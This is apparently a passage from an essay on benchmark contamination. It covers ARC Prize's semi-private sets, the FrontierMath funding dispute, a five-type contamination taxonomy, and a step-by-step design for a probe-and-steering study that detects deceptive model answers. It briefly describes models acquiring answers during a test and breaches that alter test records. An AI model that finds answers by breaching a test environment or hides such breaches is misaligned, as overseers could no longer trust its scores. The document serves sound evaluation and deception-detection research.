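ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, calls its main test sets semi-private because it has to send the tasks to commercial models on other companies' servers. It requires those companies not to retain the data, turns off web search, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run verified tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a data retention requirement. Only a few trusted parties can access the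 separate private set that ARC Prize uses for its competition.

ARC Prize also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. But a company that releases several models still gets several scores on the same tasks, so some adaptive reuse remains.

To look for leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Solutions to the public evaluation tasks are on GitHub, which many developers use for training data, and ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says this tends to raise public scores. If the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may be leaking too, but the gap would also narrow if models approached 100% on both sets.

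For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within 3 percentage points of each other. This is strict because the semi-private set has only 120 tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). At 50% accuracy, the semi-private score alone has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a program that had seen no leaked tasks would still fail this requirement about half the time.

Regularly replacing the test questions limits the damage from a leak, although Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that each new set soon ends up in training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* favours tests in which no item is too similar to any training example. Outsiders can check for such similarity only if the training data is public.

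A test made of unsolved problems has no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A problem will lose this protection once someone publishes its solution.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned 300 of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns these problems and has their statements and solutions, except for 50 for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians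 who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

When this became public, Epoch pointed to two safeguards. The first was a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, which Epoch described in a reply quoted in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Outsiders can't check such an agreement. The second was the held-out set, but bruce noted in *bruce's Shortform* that it didn't exist yet.

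The accounts of the held-out set also differed. Search Engine Journal quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to these problems, but Epoch's clarification says that OpenAI would get the problem statements. Judging by the experiments with planted translations, statements probably help much less without their solutions, but a company could hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

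None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI later compared the scores of OpenAI's models on the two kinds of problem. The first two rows below come from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the third comes from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model | Tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
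| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what a leak would cause. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the held-out problems, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points better to 25 points worse, so the held-out set is too small to rule out substantial inflation. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, which Epoch could check by comparing how another company's models score on each group.

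### Faulty items in a private test

Critics of private tests object that outsiders can't find the faulty items, and FrontierMath is a good example. Epoch AI initially re-reviewed a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed that 10% had errors, to be cautious. But its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

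Secrecy only partly explains such errors, because OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Publishing a test lets outsiders audit it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. FrontierMath published only 12 problems. If these had been a random sample with the same error rate as the rest, about five would have contained errors, enough to alert careful readers.

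A benchmark's creators can keep most items private and publish a random sample. They can also pay outside reviewers to check the private items in confidence, and publish the whole set when they retire it. If someone finds a wrong label after the team opens a sealed set, reviewers should decide on the correction without seeing the probe's or model's output. The team should then report the score with and without the correction.

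### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo and colleagues order their five types of contamination so that each can survive the main safeguard against the one before it.

| Type | What reaches the model | Safeguard it defeats | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, even if reworded | None, if the test is public | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | Private items | Check whether the sources are public; require several sources per answer |
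| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Checks on the sources, which predate the outcome | Ask about events after the model's training cutoff |
| Distributional | Many examples with the same pattern | Newly written items | Change names and numbers; add irrelevant details |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | All of the above | Isolate the test, read the records and monitor the boundary |

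In the invented study of deceptive answers, a new story about a car dealer could still be contaminated in the distributional sense if the model has read thousands of similar stories. The team can decide in advance on changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different product, and report the scores before and after making them. A difference larger than expected by chance would be evidence, but not proof, that the model relies on familiar patterns.

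Angulo and colleagues also offer a disclosure form on which researchers mark each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The form can't prevent false claims. Even the sample record in their paper marks acquired contamination as controlled, although nobody had monitored the boundary of the test environment, which makes it unknown under their own rules.

### Tests that models can answer but not train on

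Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing benchmarks in a form that can't be used for training. As a model reads a prompt, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token at each layer. The model needs only these lists and the last token's activations from the next-to-last layer to begin its answer, but training requires the tokens themselves. Benchmark creators would publish the stored numbers and the correct answers, but not the text of the questions. To test a model other than the reference model that produced the numbers, evaluators would first have to translate them into a form the new model can use.

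The paper has no experiment that shows the whole scheme working. It acknowledges that attackers have recovered prompts from stored keys and values, although this is harder with many newer models. An attacker may also be able to simply ask the reference model to repeat a question, since a model that can answer it from the stored numbers can probably repeat it too. Anyone could then train on the text. The paper suggests withholding the reference model's weights for stronger protection, but evaluators would then depend on a third party again.

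Poor translation between models could also lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. The method suits single questions much better than agent tests. For now, private sets and encryption are more practical.

### The deception study from start to finish

Suppose the team starts again with 40 newly written scenario families of 10 prompts each. It studies an open model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send the prompts to a company. If it needs a model to judge the steering answers, it runs that one locally too.

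1. Remove identifiers. The team replaces names like "dec_017" with random codes, stores the labels in a separate file and shuffles the rows. It then reads several complete inputs to make sure that no label has slipped in.
2. Run text-only baselines, with each family on one side of every split. Suppose word counts reach an AUROC of 0.85 because "secretly" occurs mostly in deceptive prompts. The team evens out such words across all the families until the score falls to, say, 0.60. It shouldn't rewrite only the prompts that the baseline classified correctly, because that would make the baseline look weaker than it would be on new prompts.
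3. Cross format with label. In half of the families, three of the five deceptive prompts and three of the five honest ones are emails, and the others are chat messages. The other families have two emails of each kind. Across the whole dataset, each combination of format and label has 100 prompts.
4. Divide the families at random, with 24 for fitting, 8 for selection and 8 for the sealed set. Each set gets equal numbers of the two kinds of family from step 3. A colleague takes the sealed families, generates the model's unsteered answers, and has two people check the labels without seeing any probe scores.
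5. Choose the layer and strength. The team fits 32 probes on the 240 fitting prompts and compares them on the 80 selection prompts, then does the same with its 224 steering combinations. Strong vectors benefit more from luck, so it takes the weakest strength that comes within one standard error of the best result.
6. Compute null scores. The team fits 200 probes to labels shuffled within families and lets each choose its own layer on the selection set. It also draws 20 random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If the real probe barely beats the null probes on the selection set, the team should improve the study before using up the sealed set.
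7. Write the plan. The probe must beat 95% of the null probes and the text-only baseline, and it must do better than chance within each format. The steering vector must produce more honest answers than all 20 random vectors, without making the model confess to faults that don't exist.
8. Open the sealed set once. The program scores the probe, the steering vector, the baselines and the nulls together, and the team reports all the results, including those for each family.

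Cross-validating over the 32 open families, as in the inner loop of nested cross-validation, would make the choice of probe layer in step 5 more reliable.

### How many families to seal

At the earlier correlation of 0.5, the 80 sealed prompts give only about as much information as 15 independent ones. If the probe gets 80% of them right, the standard error is 10.5 points, and a rough 95% interval runs from 59% to 100%. A probe that is no better than chance would score above 72% about one time in twenty. The result could therefore show that the probe beats chance, but a 10-point lead over the text-only baseline could easily be luck.

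| Sealed families | Prompts per family | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 15 | 10.5 points |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 15 | 10.2 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 29 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 32 | 7.1 |
| 36 | 10 | 360 | 65 | 4.9 |

Spreading the 80 prompts over 20 families instead of eight cuts the standard error by about a third, while doubling the number of prompts in each of the eight families barely changes it.

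The team could also seal 16 of its existing 40 families and use cross-validation on the other 24 to choose the settings. That would reduce the standard error to 7.4 points without any new writing, but it would leave less data for fitting and selection.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

No single step in the protocol covers every threat, and each safeguard leaves something unchecked.

| Threat | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
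|---|---|---|
| Test items in the model's training data | New items, kept private | Public sources and familiar story patterns |
| Near-copies in the fitting data | Grouped split | Cues that occur in every family |
| Words that predict the label | Text-only baselines and balanced wording | Cues that the baselines are too weak to find |
| Label-revealing format | Random identifiers; every format with every label | Formats that the team didn't vary |
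| Settings chosen on the test set | Separate selection set; sealed set opened once | A poor choice of settings; later studies that reuse the sealed set |
| High scores from meaningless probes | Null probes with the same choice of layer | Confounds that the real probe detects |
| Steering effects from disruption or answer letters | Random vectors of equal length; balanced letters | What the vector represents |
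| Answers found during the test | Isolation and a review of the records | Breaches that also alter the records |
| Wrong labels | Independent review before the opening | Disagreement about what counts as deception |
| Too few independent examples | More scenario families | Kinds of situation that no family covers |
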